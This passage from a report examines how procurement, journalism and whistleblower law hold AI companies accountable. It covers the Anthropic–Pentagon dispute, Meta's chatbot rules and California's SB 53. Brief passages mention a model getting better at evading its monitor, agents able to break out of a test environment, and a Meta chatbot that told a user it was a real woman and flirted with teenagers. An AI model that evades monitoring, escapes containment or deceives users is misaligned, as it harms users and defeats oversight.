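The General Services Administration (GSA) has proposed a broader clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March. It would have required contractors to identify the AI systems they used on a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* warned that contractors would also have had to give the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose.

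GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA postponed the clause within three weeks. A June revision focused on language models that process government data. It kept the duty to follow the neutrality principles and extended obligations to subcontractors, but capped liability, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The quick postponement suggests that sellers have considerable influence over the terms of their own contracts.

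### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted the same freedom that GSA's first draft would have given civilian agencies. The department had used special versions of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025 and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million that July. The contract terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

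According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, threatening to designate it a supply chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude under a law for goods essential to national defence.

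Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that military contractors could not do any business with it. StratPost's *OpenAI Sidles into Pentagon as Trump Cans Anthropic* reports that within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. By May, the Pentagon had deals with seven other suppliers for classified work, according to TechYes.

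Anthropic stood to lose up to $200 million over two years from the contract, but it told the court that the wider measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns. Some defence technology companies stopped using Claude, according to the title of Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. A government can thus influence a supplier's private customers when those customers want to keep selling to the government.

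The department's case has some merit. Elected officials are accountable for military decisions, and commanders need to know that a tool will work during an operation. The department said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, and that Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time for permission to make exceptions. But Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or switch off a deployed model. The department could also have bought from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

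Courts have split over the government's response. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".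 Lin's ruling was still in effect then. Together, the decisions appear to let the department keep Claude out of its own systems, including contractors' work on them, but not impose a general boycott.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

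Whatever the court decides, the department had already gotten even Anthropic, which resisted, to drop most of its contractual restrictions before the dispute became public. Anthropic could not enforce these restrictions technically, so dropping them did not involve retraining Claude, but it did remove a limit that a court might have enforced. The dispute also showed other developers what could happen if they refused the remaining demands.

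### States and large companies as buyers

States and cities can set their own terms when they buy AI. California's 2024 purchasing guidelines require bidders to disclose generative AI and agencies to assess its risks. In 2023, San José organised the GovAI Coalition, which offers local governments a standard AI fact sheet and model contract terms. Sharing terms gives small buyers some of the influence of a large one, but sellers can still do business with cities that don't ask for those terms.

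There is little public evidence that states cancel contracts over AI safety terms, and some evidence that they do not closely examine the systems they use. CalMatters reported in 2025 that nearly 200 California agencies had told the state's technology department they used no high-risk automated systems. But the prison system was using software that scores people's likelihood of reoffending. States are unlikely to enforce safeguards for systems they do not recognise as risky.

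Large companies have obtained changes from AI developers, though often only for themselves. In early 2023, several banks and technology companies restricted employees' use of ChatGPT, partly because they feared leaking confidential information. That August, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Enterprise and promised not to train its models on business customers' data, but it continued to train on ordinary users' conversations unless they opted out. The companies' demand for privacy did not protect other users because OpenAI could cheaply offer companies a separate version.

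Corporate buyers can also enforce terms on their suppliers. Microsoft requires suppliers that handle personal or confidential data to certify each year that they comply with its data protection requirements, and its purchasing system blocks new orders for those that do not. The requirements now cover AI systems. Blocking an order is automatic and takes little effort, but it depends mostly on whether the supplier has completed the certification. For riskier work, Microsoft also asks for an independent assessment.

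The clothing industry provides better evidence that private buyers can make suppliers safer. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, about 200 brands signed a binding agreement with trade unions. Independent engineers inspected some 1,600 factories and published the results. Brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs, and they dropped scores of factories. By 2018, factories had fixed more than 80 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections.

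Where public inspection was weak, the brands succeeded because they agreed on one standard and could each threaten a factory with a serious loss of business. Companies that buy AI usually negotiate separately, and the developer may have thousands of other customers. Buyers would have more influence if they demanded the same tests and shared the results.

Buyers also have to find out that something is wrong. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of a A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references. The firm had used a language model to help prepare it. The department had accepted and published the report, and the errors became known only because a university researcher noticed them and told the press.

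## Journalism

Journalists can detect, investigate and disclose harm, but they cannot punish or compensate anyone. The reporters who published the errors in Deloitte's report, for example, could not order a refund. A story changes a company's conduct only if other people react to it. Some of those people are officials, but customers, investors and employees can react on their own, so reporting can still have some effect when agencies do little.

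### How a story becomes a cost

An investigation usually starts with a person who knows something or a document that proves it. The reporter confirms that the document is real, looks for other sources and asks the company to respond. Readers have little reason to believe an accusation that nobody has checked, and a false one can lead to a libel suit.

Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2006), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, describe what publication adds to a manager's calculation. The manager avoids misconduct when

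private benefit < reputational costs + chance of punishment × punishment

The reputational harm a company can expect from misconduct depends on who hears about it. For each group, such as customers or investors, it is the chance that the group learns of the misconduct and believes it happened, multiplied by the harm that the group's bad opinion would do to the company.

Suppose a company would save $30 million by leaving a fault in an AI tutor that it sells to schools. It faces a 5 per cent chance of a $100 million fine, an expected cost of $5 million. Schools that learned of the fault would cancel contracts worth $80 million, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that they find out on their own. The company therefore expects to lose $13 million in all and leaves the fault alone. If reporters raise the chance that schools find out to 40 per cent, the expected loss of contracts is $32 million,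 and the company fixes the fault even without the threat of a fine. But if the fault hurt only people outside the schools, and schools would cancel just $20 million of contracts over it, the total expected loss would be $13 million even with both the reporting and the possible fine.

Customers, investors, business partners and staff can all hurt a company in this way without any official acting. In 2022, customers rushed to withdraw money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX after CoinDesk reported on its sister firm's finances. Staff can be just as important as customers to an AI company. In March 2018, Gizmodo reported that Google was helping the US military analyse drone footage with AI. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, some resigned, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Losing political cover, by contrast, hurts a company only if officials then do something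 they had been avoiding.

Dyck and colleagues expect reputation to matter most when a company needs to raise money soon. A damaging news story is therefore a bigger threat to a developer preparing to sell shares than to Meta, which can fund its AI from advertising profits.

### After a newspaper closes

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter measured this effect in *When the local newspaper leaves town* by studying 33 closures of American daily papers between 2003 and 2015. They compared listed companies' factories, shops and other facilities in the affected counties with facilities elsewhere, from three years before each closure to three years after. Penalties at the affected facilities rose by 15.2 per cent relative to the others, but the number of violations rose by only 1.1 per cent, so the violations seem mainly to have become more serious.

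A declining local economy could cause both newspaper closures and corporate misconduct. To separate the effect of closures from that of the economy, Heese and colleagues used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers but had no obvious effect on factory safety. Closures that followed its arrival also led to more violations. The effect was concentrated in well-known companies, which newspapers cover most, and in counties with few papers. Toxic releases rose by 18.3 per cent, so the result does not depend only on what inspectors chose to penalise.

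The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Most facilities paid no penalty in most years, and percentage estimates can be sensitive to how researchers handle those zeros. The main results also cover only violations that federal agencies found and penalised. If agencies stopped bringing cases, recorded penalties would fall even if companies behaved worse, so a similar study of the years since 2025 could be misleading.

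Li, Peng and Zhang (2025), in *When Spotlights Fade*, found a similar effect among nearly 950,000 financial advisers. After a local paper closed, advisers in the county were about 19 per cent more likely to commit misconduct, which would raise a chance of 5 in 1,000 to about 6 in 1,000. They also became less likely to lose their jobs over it. Advisers' records were already available online to anyone, but, as with the mine safety records, people seem to have reacted more when someone brought the information to their attention.

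Both studies concern local newspapers, but national and foreign reporters follow the leading AI developers closely. The findings probably apply best to hospitals, landlords and employers that use AI, whose mistakes would rarely make national news.

### Shaming Russian companies abroad

Dyck and colleagues chose Russia because its courts gave shareholders little protection. They collected 98 cases from 1998 to 2002 in which managers appeared to be cheating outside shareholders. One company moved a shareholders' meeting to a distant place on the day of the vote so that few could attend.

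The Financial Times or the Wall Street Journal covered 17 of the 98 cases. Managers at least partly backed down in 59 per cent of those, compared with 22 per cent of the rest. Each additional article raised the chance of a full reversal by about five percentage points. Coverage in Russian had no measurable effect, even in a newspaper that the Financial Times and the Journal published jointly. Managers were therefore probably responding to the opinion of foreign investors, whose money Russian companies badly needed after the country's 1998 default.

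Worse misconduct might attract more coverage and also be easier to reverse. To account for this, the study uses the shareholdings of the Hermitage Fund, an investor that researched abuses at companies it partly owned and gave its findings to foreign reporters. Its holdings at the end of 1998 predicted which cases would get coverage, and this predicted coverage still made a reversal more likely. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because Hermitage also sued companies and gathered shareholders' votes. The lawsuits probably explain little, since its chairman said it had lost 31 of 32.

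A regulator or politician was the main cause of half of the 28 full or partial reversals, and the company changed course on its own in about a fifth. Neither foreign newspaper had covered 18 of the 28, so these shares describe how Russian companies backed down with or without coverage in those newspapers.

In a summary of the published paper, Zingales adds that coverage works only when the conduct violates widely accepted norms. That may be why other research has found weaker effects. Heese and colleagues cite a study in which American companies did not change executives' pay in response to press coverage. People disagree much more about whether high pay is wrong than about whether theft is.

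### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company, said it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Manufacturers need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell testing machines to laboratories. Theranos used its machines only in its own laboratories, so neither the machines nor the tests needed clearance, as Parloff (2015) explained in *Disruptive diagnostics firm Theranos gets boost from FDA*. Another agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), oversaw the laboratories, but its inspectors had not examined the company's own machines, according to Engadget's *Theranos blood test tech supposedly went unchecked for years* (2015).

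In *Are the Wall Street Journal's allegations about Theranos true?* (2015), Parloff acknowledged that his 2014 Fortune cover story had helped make Theranos famous. On 15 October 2015, John Carreyrou reported in the Journal that Theranos ran most of its tests on ordinary machines and that its own machines might be inaccurate. One of Carreyrou's main sources was Tyler Shultz, a former employee whose grandfather sat on the company's board.

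| Date | Event | Time from publication |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2015 | FDA inspectors finish visiting two Theranos sites | One month before |
| October 2015 | Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, suspends plans for more Theranos centres in its shops | Days |
| 27 January 2016 | CMS's finding that a laboratory endangered patients becomes public | Three months |
| June 2016 | Walgreens ends the partnership | Eight months |
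| July 2016 | CMS revokes the laboratory's certificate and bars the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from running one for two years | Nine months |
| March 2018 | The SEC brings fraud charges | 29 months |
| September 2018 | Theranos closes | 35 months |

Walgreens could do the most damage to Theranos without government action, because it hosted 43 of the company's 45 blood collection centres. The newspaper story was enough to make Walgreens stop expanding the partnership. But it stopped sending blood to the Newark laboratory only after CMS reported the danger, and it ended the partnership only after Theranos had voided two years of results from its own machines. Many business partners would probably behave the same way, since an official finding is a safer reason to break a contract than a newspaper story.

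The Journal was also only partly responsible for the official response. The FDA had recorded 14 problems before the story appeared, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. A complaint partly prompted the inspection that CMS completed in December. Theranos might therefore have lost its certificate without press coverage, though customers and investors would have learned less, and later. The SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) says the company had raised more than $700 million from investors.

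Reporters also depended on the regulators. Dark Daily, a laboratory industry publication, reports that the FDA released its inspection forms after the Arizona Republic and others requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. In spring 2016 the Journal published a detailed analysis of an unredacted 121-page CMS inspection report. According to Fortune (2016), officials or senior Theranos insiders must have leaked the report.

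### Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to the Reuters story carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

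The Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. This document showed that staff had approved such behaviour in advance, which made it harder for Meta to dismiss the conversations as malfunctions or testers' tricks.

Meta told Reuters that it made its first change before publication, removing the passages about flirting with children after the agency sent questions earlier that month. Senator Edward Markey's office wrote in a letter that Meta revised the rules only after the report made them public, but Meta's own statement is better evidence on timing. No official inquiry into the document had begun when Meta removed the passages, so this is unusually clear evidence that reporting changed a company's policy.

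Further changes and inquiries followed quickly:

- 15 August: Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation, one day after publication.
- 25 August: 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies about harm to children.
- 29 August: Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, a change that The Decoder (2025) also reported.
- 11 September: The FTC sent questions to Meta and six other companies, four weeks after publication.
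- 17 October: Meta announced parental controls, nine weeks after publication.

The parental controls are harder to attribute to Reuters, because other pressures on Meta had grown by then. The first change was also difficult to check, because Meta would not release the new rules. Meta had not yet revised other passages that Reuters had questioned. Reporting got Meta to change its rules within weeks, but a binding ban on romantic conversations with minors came from a court in New Mexico and applies only in that state.

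### Money, lawyers and missing records

American newsroom jobs fell by 57 per cent over roughly the decade to 2020, according to Li and colleagues. The remaining reporters may also have reason to go easy on companies that advertise with their employers. Local papers get about 60 per cent of their revenue from advertising, and research cited by Heese and colleagues found that they cover local advertisers too favourably. Even the Russian study relied on a weekly list of shareholder abuses that an investment bank published only until its clients objected to the bad publicity.

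Licensing deals, in which AI companies pay publishers to use their articles, could create a similar conflict. News Corp, which owns the Journal, signed one with OpenAI in 2024 that was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, and News Corp has around $10 billion in annual revenue, so it depends on OpenAI much less than a local paper depends on advertisers. A small publisher could depend more on such a deal.

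Some newsrooms have resisted such conflicts. In 2024, Reuters licensed its news to Meta for use in the company's chatbot, and less than a year later Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules. Rupert Murdoch, who controlled News Corp, had invested about $125 million in Theranos and, according to Carreyrou, refused when Holmes asked him to stop the story. These cases show that editors can publish against their owners' financial interests, but stories that editors quietly drop leave no public trace. A better test would compare how newspapers with and without AI deals covered the same companies before and after the deals began.

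Legal pressure often falls on sources as well as reporters. Theranos used lawyers to pressure Shultz, and Russian businessmen sued foreign journalists in London, where libel law favoured claimants. American law protects the press better, because a public figure has to prove that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Even so, a small newsroom may not have the money to defend a case it would win.

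Subpoenas can discourage people from talking to journalists. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists the group had spoken to. In April 2025, the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seeking reporters' records in leak investigations. This change mainly endangers government employees, including any who might leak an inspection report like the one on Theranos.

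Reporters also lose information when agencies inspect less, because there are fewer inspection reports to request. In April 2025, the federal health department laid off many of the staff who answered records requests, which slows access to the reports that do exist. Voluntary AI testing is unlikely to replace the lost information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled against a newspaper, holding that agencies can withhold business information that companies normally keep private and supply under an assurance of privacy. Developers' unpublished test results would probably qualify. Court records, such as the internal documents from Meta's trials, have become more important as a result.

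### Which harms make a story

Reporters can most easily document harm to one identifiable person. On the day it published Meta's rules, Reuters also reported that a 76-year-old New Jersey man had died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. His family and the chat messages provided most of the evidence, and readers needed no technical knowledge to see what was wrong.

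Statistical harm is much harder to find. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly rejects 12 per cent of qualified applicants from one ethnic group and 10 per cent from another. No rejected applicant can tell that the system is biased. To detect the difference reliably, a reporter would need records for nearly 4,000 qualified applicants in each group, and only the bank is likely to have them.

Journalists can do oversight work when they get the data. In 2016, ProPublica used public records on more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county to show that software for predicting reoffending made different kinds of mistakes about Black and white defendants. For a series that won a Pulitzer Prize (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*), Reuters obtained documents in which Meta estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day. ProPublica relied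 on a public records law, and Reuters relied on Meta's own estimate of the harm. Reporters have much less to find when a company never measures a harm.

Hidden technical risks may have no victim and no number that readers can interpret. If a developer's new model became better at evading the software that monitors it, a reporter would have to rely on what the developer or its evaluators disclosed. Hermitage's chairman said that some Russian companies had escaped scrutiny because their schemes were too complicated for anyone to follow, and the fund spent its own money simplifying them for reporters. Few people have a similar financial reason to explain a flaw in an AI safety test. There is also no widely accepted norm for how often a model may evade its monitor, whereas almost everyone objects to a chatbot flirting with an eight-year-old.

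Press coverage affects which problems companies fix. Meta first removed the passages about flirting with children and left others in place. A developer with a limited safety staff may likewise move people to a fault in the headlines and away from an unreported one that could do more damage.

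## Reporting by insiders

Employees can see many faults that journalists never hear about. At an AI developer, they run the safety tests, read the incident logs and hear managers argue about whether to delay a release. Insider reporting, or whistleblowing, can reveal a technical danger before it harms anyone. It also gives agencies, courts and journalists evidence they could hardly get otherwise, but the person who reports often suffers for it.

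### The decision to speak

An insider has to choose whom to tell. Managers can fix a danger fastest, but they may have caused it. An agency can demand documents if the danger falls under a law that it enforces. A reporter can only make it public. Whichever they choose, speaking makes sense for the insider when

chance that someone acts × (value of stopping the harm + reward) > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

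The value of stopping the harm is what the insider would personally give up to stop it. This value can be large, since many people report without hope of a reward.

Suppose an engineer at a listed AI developer knows that the company lied to investors about a safety test, and would give up $1 million to have the lie corrected. Reporting the lie carries a 40 per cent chance of retaliation that would cost the engineer $1 million in pay and shares, an expected loss of $400,000. If the SEC won a $20 million penalty, it might pay the engineer a fifth of that, or $4 million. Including the $1 million value of the correction, a successful case would be worth $5 million to the engineer. With a 10 per cent chance of success, a tip has an expected value of $500,000, which exceeds the expected loss, so the engineer reports. If the SEC brings half as many cases and the chance falls to 5 per cent, the tip's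 expected value falls to $250,000 and the engineer stays silent.

### Who exposed America's large frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines how American corporate frauds come to light. It starts with 2,171 shareholder class actions from 1996 to 2004, keeps suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removes weak ones, such as those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. The remaining 216 cases include Enron and WorldCom. These are alleged frauds, because the companies nearly always settled without admitting wrongdoing.

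The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had started the events that exposed it. The company's own board or management revealed 64 of the frauds. Other people and institutions exposed the remaining 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Share in the 2007 working paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 19% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14.5% | |
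| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 14% |
| Industry regulators, other government agencies and self-regulatory bodies | 20 | 13.2% | 16% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 14% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | |

The working paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), reported somewhat larger shares for employees, industry regulators and auditors, but employees were far ahead of the SEC in both versions. The short-seller count is the least certain because the researchers inferred 17 of the 22 cases from unusual trading before the fraud came out.

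Employees did well because they learn about fraud in the course of their work, while outsiders have to look for it. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration have the same advantage when they inspect a company for some other reason. Including the SEC, regulators and similar bodies exposed 30 frauds, more than employees did. The study is good evidence that insiders add to what regulators find, but it does not show that insiders could replace regulators. Frontier AI has no industry regulator to make such discoveries.

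The study may also undercount employees who exposed fraud. Dyck and colleagues credited a Wall Street Journal reporter with exposing Enron, for example, because the whistleblower Sherron Watkins came forward later. They could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off some of the journalists.

Financial rewards seem to make employees much more likely to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. Such rewards are more likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and employees exposed 41 per cent of the health care frauds, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. There were only 17 health care cases, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for how regulated and how hierarchical each industry was. Three rewards that had already been settled were $35 million,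 $35 million and $70 million. Rewards didn't seem to attract baseless accusations, since courts dismissed, or companies settled for small sums, a smaller share of shareholder suits in health care than in other industries.

Job protection has a less encouraging record. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected staff of listed companies against retaliation, but employees' share of detections fell from 18 to 13 per cent afterwards. The 38 later cases are too few to establish a real decline, but they show no sign of the increase that Congress wanted. The share exposed by auditors, who had gained new duties at about the same time, rose from 6 to 24 per cent.

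Dyck and colleagues studied only frauds that came to light, so they could not measure how much fraud the risk of being reported deterred. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) examined this deterrent effect using the SEC whistleblower rewards that Congress created in 2010. Staff at some companies could already seek rewards under state laws because state pension funds owned shares in those companies. Accounting fraud became 12 to 22 per cent less likely at companies where the rewards were new, relative to companies where staff already had access to them. The SEC was bringing many cases in those years, so the result may not hold when it brings few.

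### Haugen and the Facebook documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in May 2021. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, the SEC and Congress. Facebook's research on teenage girls and body image attracted the most attention. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls, though Facebook pointed out that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. Other documents showed that Facebook exempted millions of prominent users from some of its rules, and that its own staff had warned that a 2018 change to the feed was rewarding angry posts.

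Some changes followed quickly:

- 14 September 2021: The Journal published the Instagram research.
- 27 September: Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13.
- 5 October: Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee.
- 18 November: A group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram.
- 7 December: Instagram introduced reminders to take a break and promised tools for parents.

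The pause is the best evidence that the disclosure changed Facebook's conduct. Forty-four attorneys general had asked the company to drop the children's version in May, but it continued for four months, then paused 13 days after the Journal's story. The attorneys general's investigation eventually had a larger effect, since it led to the states' 2023 suit and the settlement with Meta. Haugen's lawyers also filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, but none is known to have led to an SEC case against the company.

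Haugen's disclosure may also have made Meta more secretive. In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that after the leak, the company's lawyers began screening research on sensitive subjects, including children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. If the employees are right, Meta will have written less down, and later insiders will have less to disclose.

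### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Koch runs a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told the Senate that the agreement also barred people from saying they had signed it, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

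The news site Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024. Within a week, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares, and it released most of them from the promise. No court or agency had ordered this, so it is a clear case of publicity changing a company's conduct. OpenAI was also competing for researchers, who could imagine being asked to sign the same agreement.

Private AI developers have unusual power over their staff because shares can make up much of an employee's pay, and employees usually can't sell them unless the company arranges a sale. That power should weaken at Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly, at least over employees who are free to sell.

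In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them too little protection, because those laws cover reports of illegal conduct and many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise, to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. In October, OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns. The letter probably had a larger effect on legislators, who began to write protections for AI employees.

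### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

Insiders at AI companies have continued to speak, with mixed results:

| Date | What insiders disclosed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Twelve former OpenAI employees told a court that ending the nonprofit's control would betray the company's mission | OpenAI said in May that the nonprofit would keep control |
| August 2025 | Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots | Meta removed the passages about flirting with children |
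| November 2025 | Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, alleged in a lawsuit that its robots could fracture a skull and that it fired him for saying so | Figure denied it and blamed poor performance; no safety change is clearly due to the suit |
| January 2026 | A senior OpenAI safety executive objected internally to a product launch and raised concerns about children | OpenAI dismissed the executive within weeks |
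| February 2026 | The Journal reported that OpenAI staff had discussed a user's violent conversations months before that user carried out a mass shooting in Canada, and that some had wanted to tell the police | Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI, which agreed within a week to refer more threatening users to police |

The Canadian case is probably the most important. OpenAI had banned the user's account in 2025 but decided that the conversations did not meet its standard for contacting the police. If insiders had not described the internal debate over that decision, the public might have learned that the attacker used ChatGPT but not that employees had seen a warning sign. The shooting itself gave ministers a strong reason to act, so the disclosure only partly explains the new policy.

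Insiders deserve less credit for OpenAI's decision about its nonprofit, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve the company's restructuring and were already negotiating with it.

The dismissed executive's case shows how hard it is to prove retaliation. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. She denies any discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues argue that coworkers who cannot tell which account is true may still decide that speaking up is dangerous.

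### What California protects

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the main state law written for frontier AI insiders. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It also bans materially false statements about those risks and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office.

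These duties matter to whistleblowers because California already protected employees who reported a breach of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can now report a developer that breaks its own published safety plan or conceals an incident. Reports about conduct that breaks no law get much less protection:

| Who reports | A breach of the law | A lawful but catastrophic danger | A lawful, smaller danger |
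|---|---|---|---|
| Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Other employees | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Contractors and outside testers | Generally not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A safety researcher's warning that a medical chatbot would kill 400 patients one at a time would not qualify. New York's general whistleblower law has no such threshold and can cover significant harm to one person.

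It is also unclear who counts as responsible for critical safety risks. According to LawAI, a court could count everyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophes. An employee who wrongly assumes they are covered could lose their job and have no protection.

The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators narrowed the law between 2 and 5 September 2025, weeks before Newsom signed it. Early drafts had covered board members as well as contractors, who often outnumber employees at AI companies. LawAI's account of the text shows that safety staff can report a catastrophic danger in advance, and any employee can report a false safety statement before anyone is hurt. The newspaper is therefore too harsh when it says the final version mostly protects reports made after harm has occurred.

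Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the law, defended the narrower version. He told the newspaper that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly and trade secrets might come out. The law protects reports made inside the company or to the authorities, which can keep secrets confidential, so this objection is weaker than it would be if the law protected leaks to the public.

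Enforcement is also weak. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.002 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because an employee can seek damages and a court order, and the company may have to prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform the board every quarter. But LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear power to intervene when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law.

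### The federal bill

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 casualties.

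Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned an agency, before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company's agents could break out of their test environment. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether present law would have protected that employee. The bill they discuss probably would, unless OpenAI could show that it had responded appropriately to the danger. They want to remove that exception because a company could cite almost any response as a defence.

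Under the bill, an employee would only have to show that the report contributed to the retaliation, and could win reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. The company could not force the dispute into arbitration. But Gitau and colleagues identify several gaps. The bill does not mention shares, which OpenAI used as leverage against Kokotajlo. It covers only breaches of federal law, although states have passed most AI rules. It also leaves out staff of independent evaluators, so METR's resident testers at Anthropic would probably have no protection against retaliation by Anthropic.

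The bill's protection also applies only after someone has spoken. The bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but many employees don't know that such agreements are unenforceable. The SEC has a stronger rule, which makes it a violation even to impose an agreement that impedes reports to the agency. It brought a record number of these cases in fiscal 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. This protection too depends on the SEC continuing to bring cases.

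Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had approved its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee. Neither the original bill nor the amendment includes a reward programme.

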